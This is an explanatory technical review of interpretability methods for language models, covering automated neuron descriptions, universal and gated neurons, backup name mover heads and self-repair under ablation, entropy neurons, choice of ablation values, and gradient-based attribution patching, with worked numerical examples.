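On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the examples that fitted their descriptions. Of the examples that activated them, only 50% fitted. A neuron described as "days of the week" was inactive on "Thursday" in one sentence but active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

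The test was strict because it counted any activation above zero. GPT-4 wrote its descriptions mostly from very high activations, so they were unlikely to cover weak ones. Huang and colleagues therefore also trained a simple classifier to predict from the activation whether a text fitted the description. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Neurons tested | No classifier, 1 neuron | Classifier, 1 neuron | Classifier, 16 neurons |
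|---|---|---|---|
| With this or a similar description | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Chosen at random | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.69 |

The classifier barely improved the result for single neurons, so counting weak activations was not the main problem. With 16 neurons, randomly chosen ones did almost as well as ones with similar descriptions. Information about a concept seems to be spread across enough neurons that a modest random group contains much of it.

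A higher OpenAI score didn't mean fewer errors either. The correlation between the two was −0.1, although this is partly because all 300 neurons had scores in the narrow range from 0.8 to 1.

### Testing the descriptions by intervention

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the descriptions identify neurons the model uses. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. Suppose the researchers replace a neuron's activation on this prompt with its activation on "The year after 2000 is". If that neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

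They used tasks of this kind for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places. For each task, they ranked the neurons in three ways and replaced growing percentages of them:

- by how well OpenAI's descriptions and scores matched the concept;
- by how strongly the neurons responded to the relevant tokens in the test and how weakly to others;
- at random.

Neurons chosen by their descriptions had about as much effect as random ones, except for numbers, where they had somewhat more. Neurons chosen by their activations had far more effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% by activation accounted for 80% of the effect of replacing the whole layer. The comparison favours the activations, because the researchers measured them on the test's own texts, while the descriptions came from other texts. Still, it shows that the activations contained useful information that the descriptions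 had lost.

They found no task on which changing one neuron changed the answer in the expected way. Even with the best ranking, they needed hundreds of neurons, so this experiment is also evidence against the idea that single neurons carry these concepts.

### Neurons that recur across models

If training tends to align certain concepts with neurons, separately trained models should develop some of the same neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* tested this with five GPT-2 medium models that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, Gurnee and colleagues found the neuron in each of the other four whose activations correlated most strongly with its own over 100 million tokens.

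With nearly 100,000 candidates, some high correlations would occur by chance. They therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, which approximates a rotation of its axes. The excess correlation is the difference between the two results. With $\rho$ for the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ for the correlation with a mixed one, it is

$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m=1}^{4}\left(\max_j \rho^{\,m}_{ij} - \max_j \bar\rho^{\,m}_{ij}\right)$$

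A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 among real neurons and 0.2 among mixed ones has an excess of 0.6. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. Only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT-2 medium (1.27%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%), and they couldn't explain the difference.

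Most universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind, usually found in the first two layers, responds to a particular word or part of a word. For 18 of the 26 letters, a neuron responds to the letter itself and more weakly to words that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token, the position in the text, a grammatical form or a topic.

The input to a universal neuron's nonlinear function is usually negative and occasionally very positive, which is consistent with the neuron detecting one thing. For other neurons, the input tends to follow a bell curve, with no clear gap between "off" and "on". A description written from such a neuron's top examples covers only one end of a continuous range, which may help explain why most of OpenAI's scores were so low.

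Many universal neurons had near duplicates in the same model, but few pairs had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that some pairs may respond to the same common feature but to different rare ones. If so, even these neurons could be polysemantic in ways that top examples don't reveal.

A follow-up, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), examines training snapshots. Universal neurons appeared early, became more common during training and mostly remained universal, especially in later layers. Setting their outputs to zero changed the model's predictions, while doing the same to all the other neurons reportedly changed little. The second result is surprising because most neurons are not universal, and Huang and colleagues found that whole MLP layers in GPT-2 XL had strong effects. It needs independent confirmation before anyone treats the other neurons as unimportant.

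### When the activation suggests the wrong effect

Gurnee and colleagues also compared each neuron's output vector with the unembedding matrix to see which logits the neuron directly raises or lowers. Neurons that raise a related group of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, become more common after the middle of the model. Near the end, many more neurons lower such a group. A few others mainly change the model's confidence and have little effect on which token it predicts.

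The neurons that make the model less likely to predict a year are active far more often when the next token is a year. Someone who looked only at the examples that activate them most would see text leading up to years and might conclude that they help predict years. The researchers suspect that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but uncertain, and keep the model from being overconfident.

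Other neurons act on attention heads. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium increases a layer 5 head's attention to the beginning-of-text token. That token is an attention sink with a short value vector, so the neuron reduces the head's output. Removing the neuron's contribution from the head's input confirmed this. A list of texts that activate the neuron could not have shown this effect.

### Newer descriptions, and features in place of neurons

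Stronger explainer models haven't removed the uncertainty. A 2026 page on Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, gives two descriptions in OpenAI's format for a GPT-2 small neuron. GPT-4 Turbo described the neuron as responding to words for personal names or locations. GPT-5 described it as responding to mentions of a particular basketball player, repeated numerals, and patterns like text art. The page shows no score for either description, so a reader can't tell which better predicts the neuron's activations.

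*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) relies much less on examples. Some heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small spread their attention widely, and their attention scores depend only weakly on content. For such a head, the total that the softmax divides by stays nearly constant within one kind of text. Gibson measured these totals on a single calibration text and treated them as fixed, which makes the heads' combined output a sum of separate contributions from each surrounding token. This let him use the model's weights to find hundreds of first-layer neurons that respond to the wider context. The method depends on those stable heads, so it doesn't extend automatically to later layers.

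Much of the work on automated descriptions has moved from neurons to sparse-autoencoder features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) describes features from several models, layers and kinds of autoencoder, and proposes other ways to score the descriptions. EleutherAI, the research group behind the paper, treats a description as a classifier that can be too broad or too narrow. For a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't", the description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, while "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow. Huang and colleagues' tests showed the same problem in descriptions of neurons.

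Features have an advantage over neurons when their descriptions are scored. Only a few features are active at each token, so a feature's top examples cover more of what it does than the top examples of a neuron whose input follows a bell curve. A higher score for features would show that they are easier to describe, but not that they are better for tracing how a model reaches its answer, so it wouldn't contradict Arora and colleagues' preference for neurons in that kind of work.

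### Gated neurons

A gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and its sign alone doesn't show which inputs produced it. The table applies the SwiGLU formula to four combinations of inputs.

| Gate input | Other input | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 11.8 |
| 4 | −3 | −11.8 |
| −1 | 3 | −0.8 |
| −1 | −3 | 0.8 |

The first and last rows have the same sign but come from opposite inputs, so they could correspond to quite different texts. A list of the highest activations would include only the first. Gerstner and Schütze found clear cases in which such small negative gate values mattered, so treating the gate as off below zero can be wrong.

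SwiGLU also lets activations grow without limit as the gate input rises. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) tests a gate called MemGLU, whose output peaks at an input of about 0.88 and then falls back to zero. In models with 9 and 30 million parameters, the two gates performed within about 0.1% of each other, and each did better at one size. In a MemGLU neuron, the texts that match the gate most strongly would produce almost no activation, so they would not appear among the top examples. These models are tiny, though. Suppressing large gate values in models already trained with SwiGLU made them worse, so high activations do matter in the gated models people now use.

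Gerstner and Schütze studied the function of gated neurons without using any texts. They measured the cosine similarity between each neuron's input and output vectors. A value near 1 means the neuron adds more of the direction it detects, which they call enrichment, and a value near −1 means it removes that direction, which they call depletion.

In one of their examples, the gate responds when a verb is likely to come next, and the input vector detects the prediction "review". When both conditions hold, an enrichment neuron strengthens that prediction and a depletion neuron weakens it. If the two neurons have the same gate and input vectors, their activations are identical on every text, so any description written from those activations is the same for both.

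In all 12 models studied, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen, Mistral, OLMo and Yi families, enrichment was more common in the early and middle layers, while later layers tended towards depletion. The depletion in later layers resembles the behavior of the neurons near the end of GPT-2 that lower the logits of likely tokens. Because the comparison uses only weights, it doesn't depend on a choice of dataset. But it doesn't identify the concept a neuron detects or measure how much the neuron's output changes the model's answer on a given text.

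## Direct effect and ablation: name mover heads and entropy neurons

Gerstner and Schütze compare weights, which doesn't measure how much a neuron changes the model's answer. To measure that, researchers usually either compute the unit's direct effect on the logits or ablate the unit and record the total effect. In GPT-2 small, the two results differ for some of the best-studied units. Name mover heads, which write the correct name in indirect object identification, have large direct effects, but removing them hardly changes the answer. Entropy neurons in the last layer have almost no direct effect on which token the model prefers, but removing them changes the model's confidence.

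### Finding the heads that write the name

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, examined how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The next word should be "Mary", the name that isn't the subject of the second clause. They measured the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the other one. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the difference averaged 3.56, and the model preferred the correct name 99.3% of the time.

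They used a technique they call path patching to search for the heads behind this difference. They ran the model on a sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names. Then they reran the original sentence with one head's output taken from the copy and every other head's output held at its original value. The head could then affect the logit difference only directly or through later MLPs, so path patching measures something slightly broader than the direct effect defined earlier.

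Five heads in the later layers stood out. Heads are written as layer.head, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9. Replacing the output of 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 greatly lowered the logit difference, and Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. Replacing the output of 10.7 or 11.10 raised it, so they called these two negative name movers.

They then used direct logit attribution to measure what the heads wrote. For each name, they took the dot product of the head's output at the last token with that name's column of the unembedding matrix. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that the heads copy names in general, they passed each name's vector through a head's value and output matrices, as if the head had attended to nothing else. For the three name movers, the name's logit was among the top five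 more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Direct logit attribution can't find the heads that influence where the name movers attend. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 attend from the last token to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to "John". None was among the five heads with large direct effects. But when Wang and colleagues replaced these four heads' outputs with those from a sentence in which the two people had swapped roles, so that Mary gave the drink, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model preferred the wrong name.

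### Removing the name movers

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, although they had expected the task to fail.

Repeating the path patching on the ablated model showed why. The negative name movers now lowered the correct name's logit less, and head 10.7 raised it slightly. Several heads that had contributed little before became the main contributors. Wang and colleagues chose the eight with the largest effects that had no other role in the task, and called them backup name movers. Only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Of the others, two copy both names equally and two attend mostly to "John".

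Later, McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to the two negative heads. This fits copy suppression, because a head that lowers the logit of a predicted name has less to suppress once the name movers stop predicting it.

Backup heads also make it hard to judge whether an explanation is complete. With all other heads ablated, the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' full explanation gave a logit difference within 0.46 of the whole model's. A simpler version with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1, so it scored better on this test. But when they removed groups of heads from both the simpler version and the whole model, the whole model did much better because it still had its backups. Even the 26 heads failed the hardest version of this removal test, in which a search found groups of heads whose removal left the logit differences of the explanation and the model up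 to 3.09 apart.

### Two ways to lose 1 out of 3

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference. When a researcher ablates it, backup heads add 2, so the logit difference falls by only 1. The head's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1.

The same two numbers can arise without any backup. A later unit might read the head's output and subtract 2 from the logit difference. Ablating the head removes that input, so the unit no longer subtracts anything.

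| | Head, before | Later units, before | Head, after | Later units, after | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| Erasure | 3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the backup case, the head contributed 3 to the model's logit difference in the normal run, and the ablation understates that contribution. In the erasure case, the head's net contribution was only 1, and the direct effect overstates it. To distinguish the two cases, a researcher has to compare the later units' direct effects before and after the ablation.

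A decomposition in Wendler (2024), *Direct logit attribution*, leads to a formula that covers both cases. Let $a$ be the head's write and $R(a)$ everything that later units add to the stream. Leaving out normalisation and what earlier units wrote, the logits are $W_U a + W_U R(a)$, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. Setting $a$ to zero therefore lowers them by

$$\underbrace{W_U a}_{\text{direct effect}} + \underbrace{W_U\big(R(a)-R(0)\big)}_{\text{effect through later units}}$$

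For the logit difference in the example, the first term is 3 and the second is −2. For the four heads that steer the name movers, the second term is the large one.

### Compensation in larger models

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced the output of one whole attention or MLP layer with its output on other prompts and measured the logit of the model's top answer.

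For most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than its direct effect. This was unexpected, because removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In the paper's examples, removing an attention layer made one later attention layer contribute more to the answer. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

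Later attention layers accounted for much more of the response when the ablated attention layer was early. At layer 23, where the compensation followed the direct effect most closely, almost all of the compensation came from MLPs that stopped erasing. The ablation result there is closer to the layer's true net contribution than the direct effect is.

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups result from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. However, DeepMind trained this Chinchilla model without dropout, so compensation must have another cause, at least in that model.

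Replacing a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of the smaller models. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. In the example above, self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2.

Many heads in later layers had some self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that the average is a poor estimate for any one token. On some tokens, removing a helpful head raised the correct token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M with substantial direct effects, Rushing and Nanda found no clear relationship between its direct effect and the change after ablation.

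A few neurons often accounted for much of the repair. When a head in layer 30 of Llama-7B was ablated, the most responsive neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But the neurons differed between texts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. A fixed list of backup neurons for each head therefore seems unlikely to work.

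### Compensation by normalisation

Rushing and Nanda also found compensation where no later head or neuron could have caused it. In Pythia models, a layer's heads and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation comes after a head in the last layer. Ablating the head tends to shorten the residual stream vector. Normalisation then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything else in the stream.

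Let $S$ be the divisor before the ablation and $S'$ the divisor after it. With $\ell$ for the correct token's original logit, measured relative to the average logit, and $\Delta DE$ for the change in the head's direct effect, the logit changes by

$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\ell + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE$$

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation removes all of it. If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, so a 2% change in the divisor offsets more than a third of the expected 0.5 drop. If the ratio is 1.06, the logit rises by 0.07, and the head appears harmful.

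In many layers, normalisation repaired an average of around 30% of the ablated head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to get this figure, and they treat it as only a rough indication. They recommend holding the normalisation fixed during an ablation, or at least not replacing the head's output with zero, because that reduces the residual stream's norm the most.

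### Whether later units react to the loss

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) shows how easily an ordinary ranking misses backup heads. It ranks 141 heads of GPT-2 small in two ways, leaving out the three name movers. When heads are ranked by the damage from ablating each one in the intact model, a backup head outranks a randomly chosen other head 60% of the time, little better than chance. When they are ranked by how much each head's effect grows once the name movers are removed, the figure rises to 94%. Training can also change the amount of compensation. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that self-repair of head 9.9 grew as GPT-2 small was trained further on indirect object identification.

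Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later units respond to a unit in the same way whether or not it is ablated. Words like "backup" and "repair" suggest instead that later units detect a loss and respond to it. Ahmad et al. asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53–57% of the preference for the correct verdict.

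They moved the core's activation in steps from its value on a statement to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much a later unit contributed to the verdict. If $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal activation, 0 for the midpoint and −1 for the opposite statement's activation, their proposed rule is a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

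A negative slope $\gamma$ means the unit contributes more as the core's signal weakens. Of the 81 later units and directions they tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those were negative. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the name task followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

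This is good evidence against backups that stay off until the signal falls below some threshold, but it doesn't rule out backup in the sense of the table above. If removing the head in that table corresponds to moving $\lambda$ from 1 to 0, the backup and the erasing unit both have a slope of −2 and differ only in "own", which is 2 for the backup and 0 for the erasing unit. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task apart from the name sentences, and chose units whose weights raise or lower words about truth, so the large share of negative slopes may not hold more widely.

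In their experiment, normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response they checked, far less than Rushing and Nanda's 30% might suggest. The percentages have different denominators and come from different interventions. Replacing a neuron's activation with its activation on a similar statement doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream vector.

### Neurons that write where the unembedding barely reads

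A unit can also affect the output mainly through normalisation. The neurons that Gurnee and colleagues describe as changing the model's confidence work this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these entropy neurons use normalisation to change confidence. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, so high entropy means low confidence.

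The neurons have unusually long output vectors, so their write norms can be large. But those vectors hardly favour any token over another. Stolfo and colleagues measured this with the variance, over all tokens $t$, of the cosine similarity between the output vector and each token's unembedding column $u_t$:

$$\text{LogitVar} = \operatorname{Var}_t\!\left(\frac{u_t\cdot w_{\text{out}}}{\lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert}\right)$$

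A low value means the neuron shifts all logits by similar amounts, which barely changes the probabilities. Training usually penalises large weights, so Stolfo and colleagues reasoned that vectors this long must be useful in some other way.

When the 768 directions of GPT-2 small's residual stream are ranked by how strongly the unembedding matrix responds to them, the response is close to zero for roughly the last dozen. Entropy neurons write almost entirely along these directions. This lengthens the residual stream vector while adding almost nothing that the unembedding matrix responds to, so the final normalisation shrinks the vector's other components.

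Suppose the residual stream has two numbers and the unembedding matrix uses only the first. The stream is (3, 0), and the logits of "Mary", "John" and "them" are 5, 2 and 0. An entropy neuron then adds (0, 4), which changes the stream to (3, 4) and increases its length from 3 to 5, so after RMSNorm every logit is 3/5 of its previous value.

| Token | Logit without the neuron | Probability | Logit with the neuron | Probability |
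|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 5 | 0.947 | 3 | 0.823 |
| "John" | 2 | 0.047 | 1.2 | 0.136 |
| "them" | 0 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.041 |

The order of the tokens is the same, but the probabilities are spread more evenly. With the divisor fixed, the neuron's direct effect on every logit is zero, even though the neuron lowers the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" from 3 to 1.8.

Lower confidence helps when the top prediction is wrong. The neuron raises the loss from 0.06 to 0.19 if "Mary" is correct and lowers it from 3.06 to 2.00 if "John" is correct. Counting only those two outcomes, the neuron reduces the average loss if "John" is correct more than about 12% of the time.

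### Separating the two routes by ablation

Entropy neurons are in the last layer, so no later head or neuron can respond to them. Stolfo and colleagues therefore needed to separate only two routes to the output, one directly through the unembedding matrix and one through the divisor in the final normalisation.

They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss, once with the divisor recomputed (the total effect) and once with it held at its original value (the direct effect). If $TE$ and $DE$ are the averages of these effects over many tokens, the share of the effect that depends on the divisor is $1 - DE/TE$.

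Stolfo and colleagues compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small with 100 randomly chosen neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects were about the same for the random neurons, but for the entropy neurons the direct effect was much smaller, in some cases only a small fraction of the total. Across the last layer, the neurons that wrote most along the unread directions also depended most on the divisor. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and Llama-2-7B.

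GPT-2 small becomes very confident once a passage starts to repeat, because induction heads can predict each next token. Neuron 2378, an entropy neuron in the last layer, limits this confidence. Stolfo and colleagues repeated passages of 100 tokens and, during the second copy, kept the neuron's activation from rising above its average on the first. The entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%.

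They also tested what activates the neuron. When they forced the strongest induction head to attend only to the first token, the neuron's activation fell sharply. When they also did this to two more induction heads, the activation fell close to its level on the first copy. Direct logit attribution alone would show that the induction heads raise the next token's logit, but not that they also activate a neuron that limits confidence in that token.

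The same study also describes token frequency neurons, which shift predictions toward or away from the overall frequencies of tokens. Stolfo and colleagues used "direct effect" for the change in loss when they held the logits fixed along the token frequency direction. These neurons change the logits directly, so ordinary direct logit attribution can detect them even if this "direct effect" is small.

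### Choosing the replacement value

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal methods in interpretability, make the replacement value explicit when they define a unit's effect. On a measure $m$ for input $x$, the effect is

$$m(x \mid z = z_1) - m(x \mid \text{do}(z = z_2))$$

where $z_1$ is the unit's normal value and $z_2$ is its replacement. They call this the indirect effect, because the input acts on the output through the unit. McGrath and colleagues use that name for the part that reaches the output only through later units, and call the whole change the total effect, as here.

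Suppose a head adds 5 to the logit difference on one sentence, adds 4 on average over similar sentences, and adds 2 on a particular other sentence. If no later unit responds and the divisor is fixed, the results are:

| Replacement | Loss | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 5 | What if the head wrote nothing? |
| Mean | 1 | What did the head add that was particular to this sentence? |
| Value from the other sentence | 3 | What if the head had carried that sentence's information? |

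A constant that carries no information about Mary or John may account for 4 of the loss of 5. A head that always adds 5 would score zero if its output were replaced with the mean. The loss of 3 depends on which other sentence supplies the replacement, so researchers usually average over many sentences. That average would equal the result of using the mean if everything after the head were linear, but in a real model it generally doesn't.

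One reason is the length of the stream. If a head writes (3, 4) on half of the sentences and (3, −4) on the rest, each write has length 5, but their mean, (3, 0), has length 3. Replacing the write with the mean can therefore shorten the stream. Rushing and Nanda saw this pattern for a head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output from another text, on 99% when they replaced it with the mean, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero.

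The effect of mean ablation also depends on which texts are averaged. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same wording but three different names. This kept the grammar and the information that a name comes next, but removed the information that one name had appeared twice. Averaging over their original sentences would have kept that information, which the task requires. They had also tried replacing activations with zero, but the results were noisy.

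A replacement can do less damage without being more accurate. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced a random half of the entries in the heads' weighted sums of values, trying each entry's most common value as well as the usual replacements. The table gives the percentage of next tokens the models predicted correctly.

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
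|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 60.1 |
| Most common value | 44.5 | 51.3 |
| Mean | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| Zero | 41.8 | 48.0 |
| Values from random tokens | 27.5 | 26.1 |

Values from random tokens did the most damage because they remove information and also add signals from another text, which conflict with the half that remains. Substituting a constant is better for finding out which parts a model can do without. Substituting a value from a matched sentence with another name is a more specific test of whether a unit carries the name.

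On Ahmad and colleagues' scale, setting a neuron's activation to zero can have opposite effects on two inputs. Suppose the activation is 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false counterpart. The midpoint is 3, and each activation differs from it by 1. Setting the activation to zero gives $\lambda = -3$ on the true statement, which reverses the neuron's signal and triples its strength. On the false statement, it gives $\lambda = 3$, which triples the original signal. Replacing both activations with the mean of 3 removes the signal in this pair. In another pair, with activations of 3.6 and 3.4, replacing both with 3 gives $\lambda = -5$ for the first statement and $\lambda = 5$ for the second.

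## Gradient scores and the neurons behind subject–verb agreement

Ablation needs a separate run of the model for every unit. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on one prompt of 1,024 tokens, far too many to ablate one at a time. Gradients can estimate the effect of ablating each one from a single backward pass. The estimates are often good enough to find the important units, but they fail badly in some predictable situations.

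### Pruning attention heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, asked how many attention heads a trained model needs. They studied an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer, and a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They first ablated heads one at a time. Of the 96 heads that the translation model uses to read the English sentence, only eight changed translation quality by a statistically significant amount when ablated, and four of those eight ablations improved it.

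To choose heads to remove together, they imagined a switch $\xi_h$ that multiplies a head's write. It is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head. The head's importance is the average size of the derivative of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the switch:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right| = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\,\text{write}_h(x)\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial\, \text{write}_h(x)}\right|$$

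This score is activation times gradient for a whole head. One switch controls the head at every token of a text, so the score sums over all attending and attended-to tokens in that text before taking the absolute value. Opposite effects can therefore cancel within a text but not between texts.

In the table, a negative derivative means that the head lowers the loss, so head A helps on the first text and hurts on the second.

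| | Derivative on text 1 | Derivative on text 2 | Mean | Mean of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | −0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Head B | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

A researcher who used the plain mean would remove head A first, although it affects each text three times as much as head B. For this reason, Michel and colleagues found it crucial to take the absolute value before averaging. Training also makes such cancellation likely. Scaling a head's output has the same effect as scaling its output matrix, which training has already adjusted to lower the average loss. If training has reached a minimum, the plain mean over the training data is zero for every head and can't rank them.

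Michel and colleagues then removed heads in steps of 10%, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. They could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable loss of performance, but removing more caused a sharp drop. This order worked better than ranking heads by how much performance dropped when each was ablated separately. This may be because that drop is averaged over a test set, so it can be close to zero for a head that helps on some sentences and hurts on others.

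*Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) finds that pruning by the 2019 score alone mostly removes heads from the lower layers. When the ranking also accounts for how widely each head spreads its attention, pruning removes heads from all parts of the model.

### Attribution patching

Michel and colleagues' score estimates the effect of setting a head's write to zero. Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates the effect of replacing an activation with its value on another prompt. If $n$ is the activation on the original prompt, $n'$ its value on the other prompt and $T$ the target, the estimate is

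$$\hat I = (n'-n)\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial n}$$

For a vector such as a query or key, the product is an inner product. Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the derivatives, so a researcher can get estimates for all units with about as much computation as ablating a few.

Kramár and colleagues tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the prompt named Barcelona as a city and asked for its country, and the replacement activations came from the same prompt with Beijing. They ranked units by estimated effect, then patched the top ones to measure their actual effect. Patching reveals any top-ranked unit that has little effect, but an important unit near the bottom of the ranking would be missed because it would never be patched.

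They therefore compared methods by how many runs it took to find the units with the largest true effects. Attribution patching did better than every alternative they tried, including patching units in groups. It was only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. But they assessed only the ranking of the units, so their results don't show that the estimated effect sizes are accurate.

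### When a head's attention is saturated

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but replacing an activation can be a large change. Suppose a head can attend to two tokens, whose scores before the softmax are 10 and 0. The first token's weight is 0.99995. If replacing that token's key lowers its score to 0, its weight falls to 0.5.

The derivative of the weight with respect to the score is $a(1-a)$, or about 0.000045. Multiplying this by the change of 10 gives an estimated fall of about 0.00045, while the true fall is about 0.5. The estimate is roughly 1,100 times too small because the softmax is almost flat at a score of 10.

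In the opposite direction, the estimate is too high. If both scores start at 0 and the replacement raises one to 10, the derivative is 0.25 and the estimated rise is 2.5, five times the true rise. Patching would expose this mistake. The underestimate is more harmful because it can hide a key that controls where the head attends.

Kramár and colleagues' repair is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what comes after it. If $a'_{ij}$ is the attention weight with the replaced query, the estimate for the query at token $i$ is

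$$\hat I = \sum_{j}\,(a'_{ij}-a_{ij})\,\frac{\partial T}{\partial a_{ij}}$$

For a key, they do the same at every token that can attend to it and sum the results. In the example, suppose the target rises by 3 per unit of weight on the first token and by 1 per unit on the second. The two weights change by −0.5 and 0.5, so the estimate is −1.5 + 0.5 = −1. The uncorrected estimate would be about −0.0009.

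This repair needs a separate number for every attended-to token, because the changes in a head's attention weights always sum to zero, which makes a total over tokens uninformative. Together, the corrected estimates take less computation than two extra forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, they recovered most of the important queries and keys that the plain method had missed in the largest Pythia model.

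### When two routes cancel

Gradients can also miss a unit whose effects on the target through two routes nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 5 and later layers subtract 4.5, for a total effect of 0.5. If the gradient estimate of the later layers' effect is −4.95, an error of 10%, the estimated total is 0.05, a tenth of the true value.

To deal with this, Kramár and colleagues use a method they call GradDrop. They make one estimate per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, then add up the absolute values and divide by the number of layers minus one. They subtract one because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives an estimate of zero.

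In a ten-layer model, suppose all of the neuron's indirect influence passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 5, blocking the neuron's own layer gives 0, and blocking each of the other eight gives 0.05. The score is the sum of these estimates divided by nine, or 5.4/9 = 0.6. This is close to the true value of 0.5 only by coincidence, but the neuron no longer scores near zero.

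On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three important neurons that the plain method had missed. Two of them had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is consistent with cancellation. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

This kind of cancellation tends to depend on the particular prompt, so averaging over many prompts reduces it. Kramár and colleagues recommend both repairs, together called AtP\*, for a single pair of prompts, and plain attribution patching for neurons over many pairs. They also suggest patching random groups of low-ranked units to get a statistical upper limit on the largest effect the ranking could have missed.

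### Averaging derivatives along a path

Another response to curved functions is integrated gradients, which Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues used to trace words through MLP blocks. For a single activation with replacement value $n'$ and original value $n$, the score is

$$\text{IG} = (n-n')\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial T}{\partial n}\right|_{\,n'+\alpha(n-n')}\,d\alpha$$

In the saturated example, the derivative of the weight is about 0.2 at a score of 1 and 0.00005 at a score of 10. Using the derivative at the end of each of ten equal steps, we estimate the change in weight as 0.375. With a hundred steps, the estimate is 0.487, closer to the true change of 0.5.

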